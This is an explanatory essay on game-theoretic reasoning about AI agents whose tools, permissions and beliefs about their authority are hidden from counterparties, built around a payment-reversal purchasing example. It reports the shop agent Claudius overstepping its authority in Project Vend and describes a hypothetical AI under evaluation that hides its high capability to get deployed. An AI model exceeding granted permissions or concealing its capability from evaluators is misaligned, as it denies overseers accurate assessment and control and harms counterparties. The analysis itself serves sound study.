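# Strategic reasoning when an AI system's available actions and permissions are unknown

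## What can a counterparty not see about an AI system's options?

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a language model, that plans a task in several steps and carries it out with tools. It might search the web, update a database, place an order or pay a bill. It acts for an owner, the person or organisation that puts it to work and sets its permissions. A counterparty is anyone else who must decide how to deal with the agent. For example, a supplier decides whether to start work before the agent's payment is final, a client decides how much of a job to hand over, an evaluator decides which tests to run, and a rival firm decides what prices to set when competing with the agent.

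Reasoning is strategic when the result of a choice depends on what others choose as well. Game theory, the mathematics of such choices, usually assumes that all participants know the whole situation, as Frackiewicz (2018) points out in *Quantum Penny Flip game with unawareness*. That includes knowing what everyone else is able to do. People who deal with an AI agent seldom know what it is able to do, and some do not even know that they are dealing with one. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the researcher Leon Staufer observes that website operators can no longer tell whether a visitor is a human, a legitimate agent or a bot that scrapes content.

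### Capability, tools, permission and belief

When people ask what an AI agent "can do", they may mean any of four things. Capability is what the system could do if nothing stopped it, and it depends heavily on how well the model reasons, writes code or bargains. Tools let the system act on things outside itself. A model that could easily fill in a payment form still cannot pay anyone until somebody connects it to a payment service. Permission is what the owner allows, whether software enforces the limit or the instructions merely state it. The fourth is what the system believes it may do. "Believes" is shorthand for the limits that its training, its instructions and the conversation so far lead it to act on, which may differ from the limits the owner intended.

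Official guidance sometimes fails to distinguish what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, uses "action-space", "authority" and "capabilities" to mean the range of actions an agent is permitted to take, which it derives from the tools the agent may use and the transactions it can execute. This does little harm when a company plans its own deployment, because the same people connect the tools and write the rules. But the framework later lists among the risks "unauthorised actions" that an agent takes outside its permitted scope. If the action-space holds only permitted actions, it excludes these, and a counterparty who planned around it would overlook the actions it needed to worry about.

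A list of an agent's tools does not fully show what the agent can do. The same database connection may let one agent only read records and another change them. Some agents have a whole computer and browser as their main tool, and IMDA notes that they can take any action a person could take with the same equipment.

The economics paper *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) more sharply separates what an agent can do, its "execution capability", from what it may do, its "authorization". It models one designer who delegates to one AI agent. Execution capability is the set of actions the agent can actually take, *A*, which covers both skill and tools. Authorization is the set of actions the designer's rules permit, *P*. The agent chooses from the actions in both sets, *A* ∩ *P*. The agent knows *A* but the designer may not, so Tian counts capability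 among the agent's private characteristics, along with its objective, its beliefs about the state of the world and its sources of information.

A supplier or a rival typically knows neither *A* nor *P*, whereas Tian's designer may be unsure of *A* but knows *P* from writing the rules. Tian's model also assumes that the agent obeys every restriction in the rules. This is a fair description of a limit built into software, but it excludes an agent that is mistaken about its own permissions or reads a stated limit too generously. The system's belief therefore needs to be listed separately.

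*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), a conceptual paper from a software company that reports no experiments, illustrates how fine the line can be between what an AI agent is able to do and what it is allowed to do. An agent may draft a message but not send it, or isolate an infected computer but not delete its data. In another example, a travel agent that rebooks trips may act alone only if the journey is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare difference is at most 200. Anything else goes to a human. An airline that receives a seat hold from this agent can see that it has a working connection to the booking system, but has never seen the file with the threshold that determines whether the agent can buy the ticket without somebody's approval. Armesto and Kolb add that an owner may permit two steps separately but forbid them together, such as drafting a payment instruction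 and then approving the same payment. An outsider with a complete list of the single actions an agent may take would therefore still not know which combinations are allowed.

### One agent, four kinds of change

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an agent named Claudius ran a small shop in the AI developer's San Francisco lunchroom. The agent kept the same name through two phases of the experiment, but most of the system behind the name changed.

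Claudius kept its name as its underlying model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5, and its capability rose. In phase one, its tools included notes, web search and a way to talk to customers on the office messaging system, according to Willison, in *Project Vend*. Anthropic reports that the agent used web search to find suppliers of speciality goods. For phase two, Anthropic added a customer database, a web browser, a constant view of what each item in stock had cost, and a tool for creating payment links, which let the agent collect money before ordering anything. A customer would notice a payment link, but a wholesaler answering an enquiry would have no reason to learn of any of these additions, even though it might quote a different price to an agent that now compares suppliers in its own browser.

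Anthropic restricted Claudius in two ways, by withholding a tool and by giving it instructions. Throughout phase two, Claudius had no payment interface, so that it would always check with a human before buying. This limit held because the tool was missing. Anthropic also installed a second agent as chief executive, which told Claudius in a message that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could go below a 50 per cent margin. This restriction was weakly enforced, as the chief executive granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A customer who had read the rule would therefore still have predicted the shop's behaviour badly.

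Conversations could also change what Claudius thought it was allowed to do. When a member of staff reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that person a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and after a colleague pointed this out, it said the chief executive would have to approve the hire. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a certain name. Claudius ended up announcing that a human colleague had been elected to run the business, and the overseers had to take control back. In both cases, Claudius acted on different limits although nobody with authority had changed its permissions, and the next customer had not been part of the conversation that led to the change.

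Anthropic does not report that outsiders missed these changes, and the shop's customers were Anthropic's own staff, who knew about the experiment. We can infer that a wholesaler would have missed them, because an order or enquiry does not usually include the model's name, its tools or its rules.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some direct evidence on whether people can see an AI agent's capability. In the study, 69 employees let agents buy and sell their belongings in four parallel versions of a marketplace. In two versions, each person was randomly assigned an agent running on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5, and participants did not know which they had. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku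 was the selling agent and $65 when Opus was, to the same buyer. Yet when participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 as the even point, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06.

The people who failed to notice were the weaker agents' own owners, who had told them what to sell and for how much. Anthropic calls the study a pilot with self-selected participants, and a fairness rating doesn't show whether someone could guess which model made the deal. Still, a trading partner who sees only the negotiation has less information than those owners had. Owners can publish an "agent card" or issue credentials that describe an agent's authority, but these help only to the extent that someone can check them. Even professional testers with far better access have misjudged what an agent could reach.

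### The terms of game theory

Working out the harm from this ignorance requires a model that makes the options explicit. A game, in the sense used here, has players, action sets and payoffs. The players are the parties whose choices affect the result. Each player's action set contains all the actions open to it. Every combination of actions gives each player a payoff, a number for how much that player wants the result. Higher is better, and the units are arbitrary.

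An action is a best response if no other action available to the player would give it a higher payoff, given what the other player does. When payoffs tie, a player can have several best responses. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's. Neither player could gain by changing its choice alone, so if both expected the equilibrium, both would go through with it. An equilibrium need not be good for either player, and a game may have more than one.

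The action set covers more than one of the four things above. A limit that software enforces removes an action from the set, but if the limit is only written down, the action remains available, and whether the agent takes it depends on its payoffs and on what it believes it is permitted to do.

### The custom-order example

An AI purchasing agent can place a standard order or a custom order with a parts supplier. Before the supplier learns which order is coming, it decides whether to make custom goods in advance or keep to its existing stock. Some purchasing agents can also reverse a payment after delivery, and the supplier cannot see whether this one can. In each pair below, the first number is the AI agent's payoff and the second is the supplier's.

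| AI agent's action | Supplier makes the goods in advance | Supplier keeps to stock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard order | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Custom order, paid for | (3, 3) | (1, 2) |
| Custom order, payment reversed | (4, 0) | (1, 2) |

The payoffs come from a small abstract game that Frackiewicz uses to introduce the theory of players who overlook some of the available options. His players, Alice and Bob, don't trade anything. The commercial story is an illustration added to his payoffs, and it needs some extra assumptions to fit them. A standard order gives (2, 2) whatever the supplier has done, so we have to assume that the supplier can sell goods made in advance to another buyer at no loss. Reversing the payment gains the agent nothing when the supplier keeps to stock, which would make sense if the supplier then shipped only after the payment could no longer be reversed. The story also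 treats the agent and its owner as a single player, so the agent's payoff is what its owner wants.

In the first case, the supplier knows that the agent cannot reverse payments, so the bottom row drops out. If the supplier makes the goods in advance, the agent gets 3 from a custom order and 2 from a standard one, so it orders custom. If the agent orders custom, the supplier gets 3 from making the goods in advance and 2 from not doing so, so it makes them in advance. These choices are best responses to each other, so (3, 3) is an equilibrium.

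It is not the only one. If the supplier keeps to stock, the agent gets 2 from a standard order and 1 from a custom one, and orders standard. The supplier then earns 2 whatever it does, so it has no reason to change. Both end with 2 although both would prefer 3, because the agent expects no custom work and the supplier has nothing to gain by starting it alone. The definition of equilibrium does not choose between these results. There are grounds for expecting the better one, though: both players prefer it, and for this supplier making the goods in advance never pays less than keeping to stock and sometimes pays more. (Game theorists say that it weakly dominates keeping to stock.)

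Now suppose the supplier knows that the agent can reverse payments. If the supplier makes the goods in advance, the agent does best by placing the custom order and reversing the payment, which gives the agent 4 and the supplier 0. This is not an equilibrium, because the supplier would get 2 by keeping to stock goods. The custom order without reversal, at (3, 3), is not an equilibrium either, because the agent would gain 1 by reversing the payment. That leaves the standard order at (2, 2), where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

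The custom trade does not happen in equilibrium even if the supplier decides at random whether to make the goods in advance. Suppose it does so with probability *q*. A custom order with reversal is then worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* to the agent on average, and a standard order is worth 2, so the agent stays with the standard order as long as *q* is at most one third. Above one third, the agent would order custom and reverse, and the supplier would stop making anything in advance. In every equilibrium of the full game, therefore, the agent places a standard order and the payoffs are (2, 2), as Frackiewicz also finds. Without the power to reverse, a custom order is worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* on average, and the agent stays with the standard order only while *q* is at most one half.

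A single line in the agent's permissions thus determines whether the supplier has good reason to start work early. If the agent cannot reverse the payment, making the goods in advance can bring the supplier 3, compared with 2 for stock. If the agent can reverse the payment and does, making the goods in advance brings 0. The order looks the same in both cases until the payment is reversed, and by then the goods are gone. The supplier therefore has to decide whether to start early without knowing which agent it is facing.

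## How can unknown options be represented with probabilities?

A supplier that cannot see whether an agent is able to reverse payments can still estimate the probability that it is. The supplier would probably start work early if that probability were 1%, but would not if it were 99%. But the agent's choice also depends on what the supplier thinks. An agent that expects the supplier to keep to stock will place a standard order. The supplier therefore has to guess what the agent believes about the supplier's estimate, the agent has to guess what the supplier believes about that, and so on.

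In games of incomplete information, some players do not fully know the rules, including the other players' goals, knowledge and available strategies. Players must therefore guess what the others believe, including what the others believe about their own guesses, in a seemingly infinite regress. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought this regress was the main reason game theorists had made so little progress with these games. He replaced it with a single probability distribution that every player knows.

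### Types and a lottery

The construction starts by listing each player's possible types. A type is a full description of a player's private features: its payoffs, resources and information about the others. In the custom-order example, the AI agent has two possible types, one that can reverse payments and one that cannot. The supplier has only one, because we assume it has no relevant secrets.

The next step is to specify a prior, which gives the probability of every combination of types. Harsanyi imagines a lottery that draws the types before play begins. Everyone knows the odds, but each player sees only its own type, much as card players know what is in the pack but not what the others hold. Ordinary game theory can already handle this situation, because the players know all the rules and lack only the full result of one move, the lottery.

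More practically, the lottery can also be seen as drawing each player at random from a population of different types. For the supplier, the population is the purchasing agents that might send it an order, and the prior is the share of them that can reverse payments. The economist Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi a version in which every type is a separate player. Each chooses what it would do, and the lottery then determines which ones take part. In this version, the supplier plans against two agents, one that can reverse payments and one that can't, and will meet only one of them.

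A strategy in such a game is a plan that assigns an action to each of a player's types. For example, the agent's plan might be "order custom and pay if I cannot reverse payments, order custom and reverse if I can". The agent knows which half of the plan applies, but the supplier doesn't and has to weigh both halves by their probabilities. The players' plans form an equilibrium if every type's action is a best response, on average, to the other players' plans. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II* (1968), Harsanyi showed that the Nash equilibria of the lottery game match the equilibria of the original game, so solving either game also solves the other.

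All this depends on what Harsanyi calls the Bayesian hypothesis, which is that players assign probabilities to everything they do not know and choose whatever gives them the highest average payoff. Game theorists now call the lottery version a Bayesian game.

### How a missing action becomes a bad one

Our supplier is unsure which actions the agent has, but Bayesian games are easiest to write down when every type has the same actions and only the payoffs differ. Harsanyi found a way to turn uncertainty about actions into uncertainty about payoffs. The modeller lists every action that anyone thinks the player might have and gives the whole list to every type. If a type does not really have one of the actions, the modeller gives that action an extremely low payoff for that type, whatever the other players do. The type will then never choose it, which for the purposes of the theory is equivalent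 to not having it.

Harsanyi uses a military example to illustrate that uncertainty about what a strategy would cause and uncertainty about which strategies are available can describe the same situation. An army does not know how many firearms of a certain quality the enemy has. If we define the enemy's strategies as firing a given percentage of its weapons, the army is unsure how much destruction each strategy would cause. If we define them as firing a given number of weapons, the army is unsure which strategies the enemy has.

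In the custom-order example, an agent that cannot reverse payments therefore keeps all three rows of the table, but its payoff in the bottom row becomes, say, −100. It never picks that row, because a custom order that it pays for is worth at least 1. An agent that can reverse payments keeps the original payoffs of 4 and 1.

### When should the supplier trust the agent?

Let *p* be the probability that the agent can reverse payments. If the supplier makes the goods in advance, both types of agent order custom, as before, and the type that can reverse the payment does so. The supplier thus gets 3 with probability 1 − *p* and 0 with probability *p*, an average of 3(1 − *p*). Keeping to stock gives it a safe 2. Making the goods in advance is a best response only if

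3(1 − *p*) ≥ 2, which means *p* ≤ 1/3.

Trust is therefore an equilibrium as long as no more than one third of agents can reverse a payment, even though the supplier knows that some will cheat. Above one third, the supplier would lose more from those agents than it would gain from the rest, so the custom trade disappears. Agents that cannot reverse a payment lose the trade too, because the supplier cannot tell them apart from the others.

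Whether or not the agent can reverse payments, there is an equilibrium in which the supplier keeps to stock and the agent orders standard. This equilibrium therefore exists at every *p*, so a low *p* makes trust possible but does not guarantee it.

The supplier also has to be confident that the harmless agents will accept the offer. Suppose it expects them to order custom goods with probability *x* and standard goods otherwise, and expects agents with the power to reverse always to use it. Making the goods in advance is then worth (1 − *p*)(2 + *x*) on average, which reaches 2 only if *x* is at least 2*p*/(1 − *p*).

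| Probability that the agent can reverse payments | Supplier's average payoff from making the goods in advance, if all harmless agents order custom | Smallest share of harmless agents that must order custom to make this worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 86% |
| 1/3 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | never worthwhile |

When no agent could reverse payments, the supplier risked nothing by starting early, which was a reason to expect the better equilibrium. With even a small *p*, starting early carries some risk, so that reason no longer applies. At *p* = 0.3, trust is still an equilibrium, but a supplier that expects a fifth of the harmless agents to play safe would do better to keep to stock.

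### Agents that make mistakes

A payoff of −100 stops a player from choosing an action only if the player avoids bad payoffs. In *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation*, Stuart and Hu (2002) point out that this device appears to assume rational players, and perhaps also common belief in rationality. Common belief means that everyone believes that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. They show that without it, conclusions about the original game may not hold in the transformed one. They also show how to preserve the conclusions by using a model by Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) that represents the players' beliefs explicitly.

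In the purchasing example, suppose the supplier thinks that one agent in twenty chooses more or less at random. An agent with no connection to the payment service cannot reverse a payment, even by accident. In the transformed game, the same agent could reverse one by accident, because the reversal is on its list of actions no matter how low its payoff. The supplier would therefore guard against a reversal that cannot happen.

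The device can also hide the risk that an agent will take a forbidden action. If the agent has the connection and the owner has only told it not to reverse payments, assigning a payoff of −100 amounts to assuming that it will always obey. But an AI agent may misread an instruction, or a conversation may change how it interprets its authority, as when Claudius offered somebody a job. It is safer to delete an action from the model only when software blocks it, and otherwise to estimate how often the agent will take it.

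This estimate can change the supplier's decision. Suppose a quarter of agents have permission to reverse payments and always do. The supplier's average payoff from making the goods in advance is 2.25, so trust looks worthwhile. Now suppose the other agents are technically able to reverse payments too, and a share *e* of them do so against their instructions. The payoff falls to 2.25(1 − *e*), which is below 2 once *e* exceeds one ninth. An agent can also wrongly believe that it may not reverse a payment, which makes it safer to deal with. The supplier therefore needs to estimate the probability that the agent will reverse the payment, which depends only partly on the share of agents with permission.

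### Beliefs about beliefs

A mistake about the other side's beliefs can leave both sides of a trade worse off, even when neither is dangerous. For example, a supplier may rightly believe that the agent cannot reverse payments, while the agent wrongly believes the supplier suspects it can. The supplier makes the goods in advance, but the agent expects it to sell only from stock and so places a standard order. Each gets a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3.

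A common prior cannot describe two players who are each certain of different things. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) developed a model that can, in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*. It builds on multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), which are graphs of the chance events, decisions and payoffs in a game. Arrows show what affects what and what each player sees before deciding. In the new model, each player can have its own diagram of the game and beliefs about which diagrams the others have in mind.

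The paper's example is a hypothetical AI system under evaluation. The system has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability with probability 0.9, and it chooses which level to display. A human then decides whether to deploy it. The human can see the true level and is testing for honesty. Deploying an honest system is worth 1 to the human, deploying a dishonest one −5, and not deploying 0. The AI system gets 1 if it is deployed and −1 if it is rejected. It mistakenly believes that the human cannot see its true capability and wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system.

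If both understood the real game, the system would be honest and the human would deploy it. But in the game the system imagines, the human deploys any system that looks weak, so the system does best by always displaying low capability. When its capability is high, it hides this, and the human notices and rejects it. This combination of strategies is not an equilibrium of either game, so an analyst who solved either one separately would not predict it.

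No common prior can produce these beliefs. The system gives the real game a probability of zero, both in reality and in the situation it imagines. Any prior that produced the system's beliefs would also have to give the real game a probability of zero, so the human, starting from the same prior, could not believe in it either.

A Nash equilibrium still exists in the combined model, but Foxabbott and colleagues argue that it can be a poor prediction. The human's strategy must specify what the human would do in the imagined game. The human is certain that this game is not the real one, so any behaviour in it, even a random choice, is a best response. In equilibrium, the AI system may therefore have to expect random behaviour from someone it believes to be rational.

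One proposed alternative is a finite chain of reasoning. In the example, the system believes that the human expects honest reports. It infers that the human will deploy it only if it displays low capability, so it chooses always to display low capability. The real human follows this reasoning, expects that display, compares it with the system's true capability, and deploys the system only if the two match. This result matches intuition, but it depends on the chain's starting assumption, which somebody has to supply. The paper is theoretical and does not test whether AI systems or evaluators reason in this way.

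### Learning from what the other side does

So far the supplier has had to set *p* before anything happens. If the parties interact repeatedly, the supplier can revise *p* using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that this type would have acted as the agent just did, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the supplier starts with *p* = 0.4, which is too high to trust the agent, but risks a small custom order as a trial, and the agent pays. If every agent with the power to reverse would have used it, this one must lack the power, and *p* drops to 0. If half of those agents would have paid in the hope of a larger order later, *p* falls only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, which is still low enough for trust. Without the trial, the supplier would have learned nothing, because both types of agent place standard orders with a supplier that sells only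 stock items.

*Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026) studies an adversary that knows its moves reveal what it can do. A team of robots crosses a network of roads to reach a goal with as little effort as possible, and the adversary tries to increase that effort by blocking or degrading roads. The two sides take turns. The adversary's type specifies which changes it can make to the network and which of them must come before others. The robots know the possible types and their probabilities, and they see every change.

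The game is hard to solve because it has no fixed length and ends only when the robots arrive. Rostobaya and colleagues adapted an algorithm that begins with one default plan for each side. The robots take the route that would be easiest if every road were at its most difficult, which ensures that they eventually arrive, and the adversary leaves the roads alone. The algorithm solves this small game, finds each side's best reply in the full game, adds those replies to the small game and solves it again. It stops when neither side could gain more than a small preset amount by changing its strategy. They prove that this takes a finite number of rounds.

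In one of the paper's examples, the adversary is type 1 with probability 0.8 and type 2 with probability 0.2. If the robots knew they faced type 2, it would start with the change that hurts them most. When they don't know, type 2 gives up this immediate gain and opens with the same move as type 1, so the robots learn nothing and their estimate stays at 0.8 and 0.2. They hedge with a route that costs 14 against type 1 and 29 against type 2, or 17 on average. The best route against type 2 costs 17 against that type but 53 against type 1, or 45.8 on average. Even with hedging, the robots' uncertainty raises the cost of the journey by about 17 per cent compared with knowing the type.

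Rostobaya and colleagues then let the robots hide which of two goals they were heading for. The adversary now had to choose between concealing its abilities and responding to clues about the goal. On some routes type 1 revealed itself by doing nothing, because type 2 would have made its costly change at that point. Not knowing the adversary's abilities added about 25 per cent to the robots' cost, compared with 8 per cent when their own goal was public.

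These figures come from one small network with two possible adversaries, so they may not be typical. But the example shows why a counterparty should not treat an uneventful history as proof that an AI agent has few options. If an agent with more options would have behaved the same way, the history is not evidence of few options. The counterparty also has to be able to see what the agent does. The robots see every change to the roads, but a supplier may never hear about a payment the agent reversed with somebody else.

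### Several possible action sets

Cybersecurity defenders seldom know what an attacker can do, which gives game theorists a reason to model unknown abilities. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, reviewed 80 papers to see how well the models fit the problem. The papers cover intrusion detection, stealthy attacks by well-resourced groups, defences that keep changing a system's configuration, and sharing threat information. They found that the models typically assume only one possible set of players, actions and payoffs, and that players often know each other's action sets.

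This assumption causes more problems when someone uses the model to decide what to do. Economists often use an equilibrium to describe where people's behaviour will settle, and those people don't need to calculate it. But a defender who wants to use an equilibrium strategy has to compute it beforehand, which generally requires knowing the entire game, including the attacker's options.

Collins and colleagues accept the assumption for intrusion detection, where the system has to classify actions it can observe. They also accept it for attackers who use only publicly disclosed weaknesses, because commercial scanners can list these. For stealthy attacks, they consider it incompatible with what the models are meant to describe.

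They propose modeling a family of possible action sets, {*A*₁, *A*₂, …}. The defender knows the family but has to find out through interaction which set is the real one. Harsanyi did something similar, but he also assigned probabilities to the possibilities. About a dozen of the models in the review were Bayesian games, and Collins and colleagues are inconsistent about what these leave uncertain. In the text they say it is usually the payoffs, but in a note to their summary of the models they say it is most commonly the action set. They are clear that the types in these models tend to be crude, such as a single number for the attacker's strength.

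One proposal is to base an attacker's type on something real, such as which of a system's known weaknesses the attacker can exploit. The number of types then doubles with each added weakness. Ten weaknesses give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets, and thirty give more than a billion. Likewise, an AI agent with ten tools or permissions that its owner can switch on or off has 1,024 possible combinations.

A counterparty can often avoid this by grouping the action sets according to what matters for its decision. The supplier can put all the sets that include reversing a payment into one type and all the others into a second, so it again needs only a single probability, *p*. It does not need to know whether the agent can search the web or edit a calendar. The grouping has to change when the decision does, and it covers only the options that somebody has thought of.

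### Where does the probability come from?

Many people would object that nobody has a defensible value for *p*. Collins and colleagues' review of cybersecurity models gives this objection some support. They complain that the numbers in these models are often arbitrary, and cite an influential example that treats a false alarm as a fifth as bad as a breach, with little reason to think this is true of any real system. For AI agents, the natural way to estimate *p* would be from past dealings with similar agents. But an owner can change an agent's model, tools or permissions overnight without changing its name, so past dealings may be a poor guide.

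Bayesians reply that the supplier cannot avoid taking a view. Harsanyi defines a player's subjective probabilities by the choices the player makes, so they do not have to be measured frequencies. A supplier that makes the goods in advance to earn more on average is acting as if *p* were no higher than one third, even if it has never written down a number. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, argues that other people's actions need no special treatment. Like chance events and natural disasters, they are facts about an uncertain world that we can believe in to a greater or lesser degree.

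This is a good answer to the claim that probabilities are meaningless without data, but a weaker one to the question of why the supplier should rely on its own number. Two sensible suppliers with the same information could settle on 0.2 and 0.5 and do opposite things, and we could not use the theory to determine which was wrong. A supplier's choice also does not always reveal its number. A supplier that keeps to stock may think *p* is high, or it may think *p* is low but doubt that the agent will order custom.

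The common prior is a further assumption that the two sides start from the same probabilities and know that they do. Harsanyi showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, Part III* (1968) that if the players' beliefs fit a common prior, that prior is essentially unique. This result doesn't give a supplier and an AI agent that have never dealt with each other any reason to hold such beliefs. Trust in the custom-order example doesn't require full agreement, though. The agent doesn't have to know the supplier's exact estimate, as long as it is confident that the estimate is low enough for the supplier to start early.

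A rough estimate is also enough for the supplier, because all that matters is whether the probability is above or below one third. If the supplier can justify a range of 0.05 to 0.2, and it expects harmless agents to order custom, it should make the goods in advance at any probability in that range. If it can only narrow the range to 0.1 to 0.5, the two ends lead to opposite choices. It then has to find out more about the agent, choose a number it cannot really justify, or use a decision rule that doesn't need probabilities.

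## What if the counterparty has not thought of an option the AI system has?

A supplier cannot estimate the probability of something it has never thought of. Harsanyi's method starts with a list of every action anyone thinks the AI agent might have. If the supplier has never heard of an agent reversing a payment, its list contains only standard and custom orders, and it has no reason to think anything is missing. Game theorists call this unawareness. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2026) describes it as a lack of conception rather than just a lack of information.

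### Why unawareness is not a probability of zero

A supplier that has never heard of payment reversal may act just like one that knows some agents can reverse payments but is certain that this one cannot. Both make the goods in advance. If the owner promises that its agent will not reverse the payment, the certain supplier learns nothing new. But nobody can reassure the unaware supplier about reversal without revealing that the option exists, and once it knows, it may decide to sell only what it has in stock.

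The supplier that is certain could also add a line to the contract in case its belief turns out to be wrong, but the unaware supplier would not think to do so. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) gives examples of people who benefit from others' lack of awareness. Disreputable companies rely on customers not knowing that they can complain, and an army gains from a technology that the enemy has not imagined.

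Bayes' rule cannot make a player aware of a possibility it has not thought of, because the rule only shifts probability among possibilities the player already considers. In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, Schipper (2021) therefore distinguishes learning, in which a player discards possibilities, from discovery, in which a player adds possibilities it had not thought of.

A single table that includes the missing option does not describe the situation correctly, as Frackiewicz shows with a coin game. The coin starts heads up, and neither player can see it. Player 1, then player 2, then player 1 again may turn it over, and player 1 wins if it ends heads up. With only these moves, each player has an even chance if both play well. But player 1 also has a quantum move that player 2 has never thought of. Using it first puts the coin into a state that turning it over does not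 change, and using it again on the last turn brings back heads, so player 1 always wins.

In a table that includes this move, player 2 loses whatever he does, so all his choices are equally good and he has no reason to join the game. He joins in the story because he thinks the odds are even and that his best plan is to turn over the coin half the time. The table reflects what the analyst knows, so it is a poor guide to how a player who knows less will act. Analysts can translate games with unawareness into games of incomplete information, but Frackiewicz notes that the translation allows equilibria that the theory of unawareness excludes.

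### A game for each point of view

The solution is to use several games at once. In the approach of the game theorist Yossi Feinberg, which Frackiewicz adopts, there is one game for the real situation, one for what each player has in mind, one for what each player thinks the other has in mind, and so on. For a supplier that has never considered reversal, and an agent that knows this, the family looks like this:

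| Point of view | The AI agent's options in this version |
|---|---|
| The real situation | Standard order; custom order, paid for; custom order, payment reversed |
| The AI agent's view | The same three |
| The AI agent's view of the supplier's view | Standard order; custom order, paid for |
| The supplier's view | The same two |
| The supplier's view of the AI agent's view | The same two |

All longer chains, such as what the agent thinks the supplier thinks the agent has in mind, also contain only the two options. The last row could not be different, because the supplier cannot imagine the agent considering an option that the supplier has not thought of.

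Halpern and Rêgo extend this idea to games that unfold in steps. At each decision, their model records what the player is aware of and which game the player believes it is playing. A player's awareness can grow during the game. For example, an investor who uses an unusual strategy may alert others to it.

A player in this model has a separate strategy for each game it might come to believe it is playing, because it cannot plan for discovering something it has not thought of. The strategies form a generalized Nash equilibrium if each is a best response in the game the player believes it is playing at that point. Halpern and Rêgo prove that such an equilibrium always exists. They treat each pair of player and game as a separate player in one large ordinary game, much as Selten treated each type as a separate player.

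Heifetz, Meier and Schipper developed another version, which Schipper also uses, both alone and in work with Foo. It consists of a forest of game trees, which are diagrams of possible sequences of moves. The full tree shows every possible sequence, and poorer trees lack some of its branches. When a player is unaware of an action, the model places the player's beliefs in a poorer tree, although the real game continues in the full one. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper rule out strategies that no reasonable belief about the other players could justify, rather than looking for an equilibrium.

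### The custom-order example with an unaware supplier

The supplier analyses the payoff table without its bottom row. In that version of the game, making the goods in advance carries no risk, so the supplier makes them. The agent knows the full table and knows that the supplier is using the shorter one, so it expects the goods to be ready. It places a custom order and reverses the payment, and the payoffs are (4, 0).

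A supplier that knew this agent could reverse payments would have kept to stock and received 2, so the supplier loses 2 by being unaware, and the agent gains 2. The unaware supplier acts as if *p*, the probability that the agent can reverse payments, were 0, however common reversal is. If nine in ten agents could reverse payments and did, the supplier would still start early, and its average payoff would be 3(1 − 0.9) = 0.3.

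Frackiewicz reaches (4, 0) through a different mistake. In his version, the second player knows about the extra action but thinks the first player does not. A supplier could make this mistake if it knew the payment service allowed reversals but assumed the agent had not discovered this. Knowing about an option therefore does not protect a counterparty that underestimates what the agent knows.

A supplier that doesn't know the agent can reverse the payment can lose even if it starts early less than half the time. Suppose it expects a standard order, which gives it 2 whether or not it starts early, and makes the goods early with probability 0.4. As the supplier understands the game, the agent would order custom only if this probability were above one half. But an agent that can reverse the payment gains from a custom order at any probability above one third. It therefore places the custom order,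 and the supplier gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average instead of the 2 it expected.

So far the agent has known that the supplier is unaware. Halpern and Rêgo solve a game in which one player is unsure whether the other is unaware. Player A can end the game, which gives both players 1, or pass the move to player B. B can then choose between an option that gives A 2 and B 3, and one that gives A 0 and B 2. B prefers the first but will take the second if the first has not occurred to B. If A thinks that B is unaware with probability *u*, A gets 2(1 − *u*) on average by passing. Once *u* is above one half, A ends the game and both players miss the better outcome, even if B knows about every option.

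The purchasing agent can make a similar calculation. Suppose a share *u* of suppliers has never thought of reversal and makes the goods in advance. The rest know that the agent can reverse payments, so they keep to stock. For the agent, this is the same as facing one supplier that makes the goods with probability *u*, so it tries a custom order with reversal only if *u* is above one third. If *u* is lower, the aware suppliers protect the unaware ones, who make the goods, receive a standard order and still get 2.

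### Suspecting an option that nobody can name

Many people who deal with an AI agent suspect that it can do something they have not thought of. Halpern and Rêgo call this "awareness of unawareness" and represent it by adding a "virtual move" to the player's version of the game. The virtual move stands for an action the player cannot name, which may not exist, since the suspicion could be wrong. A player can also give itself virtual moves if it expects to think of more options later.

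Suspecting that there are options they haven't thought of can change what people do. In Halpern and Rêgo's examples, an army that believes its enemy has some unknown technology may be more willing to make peace, and someone who expects to learn of more options may delay a decision.

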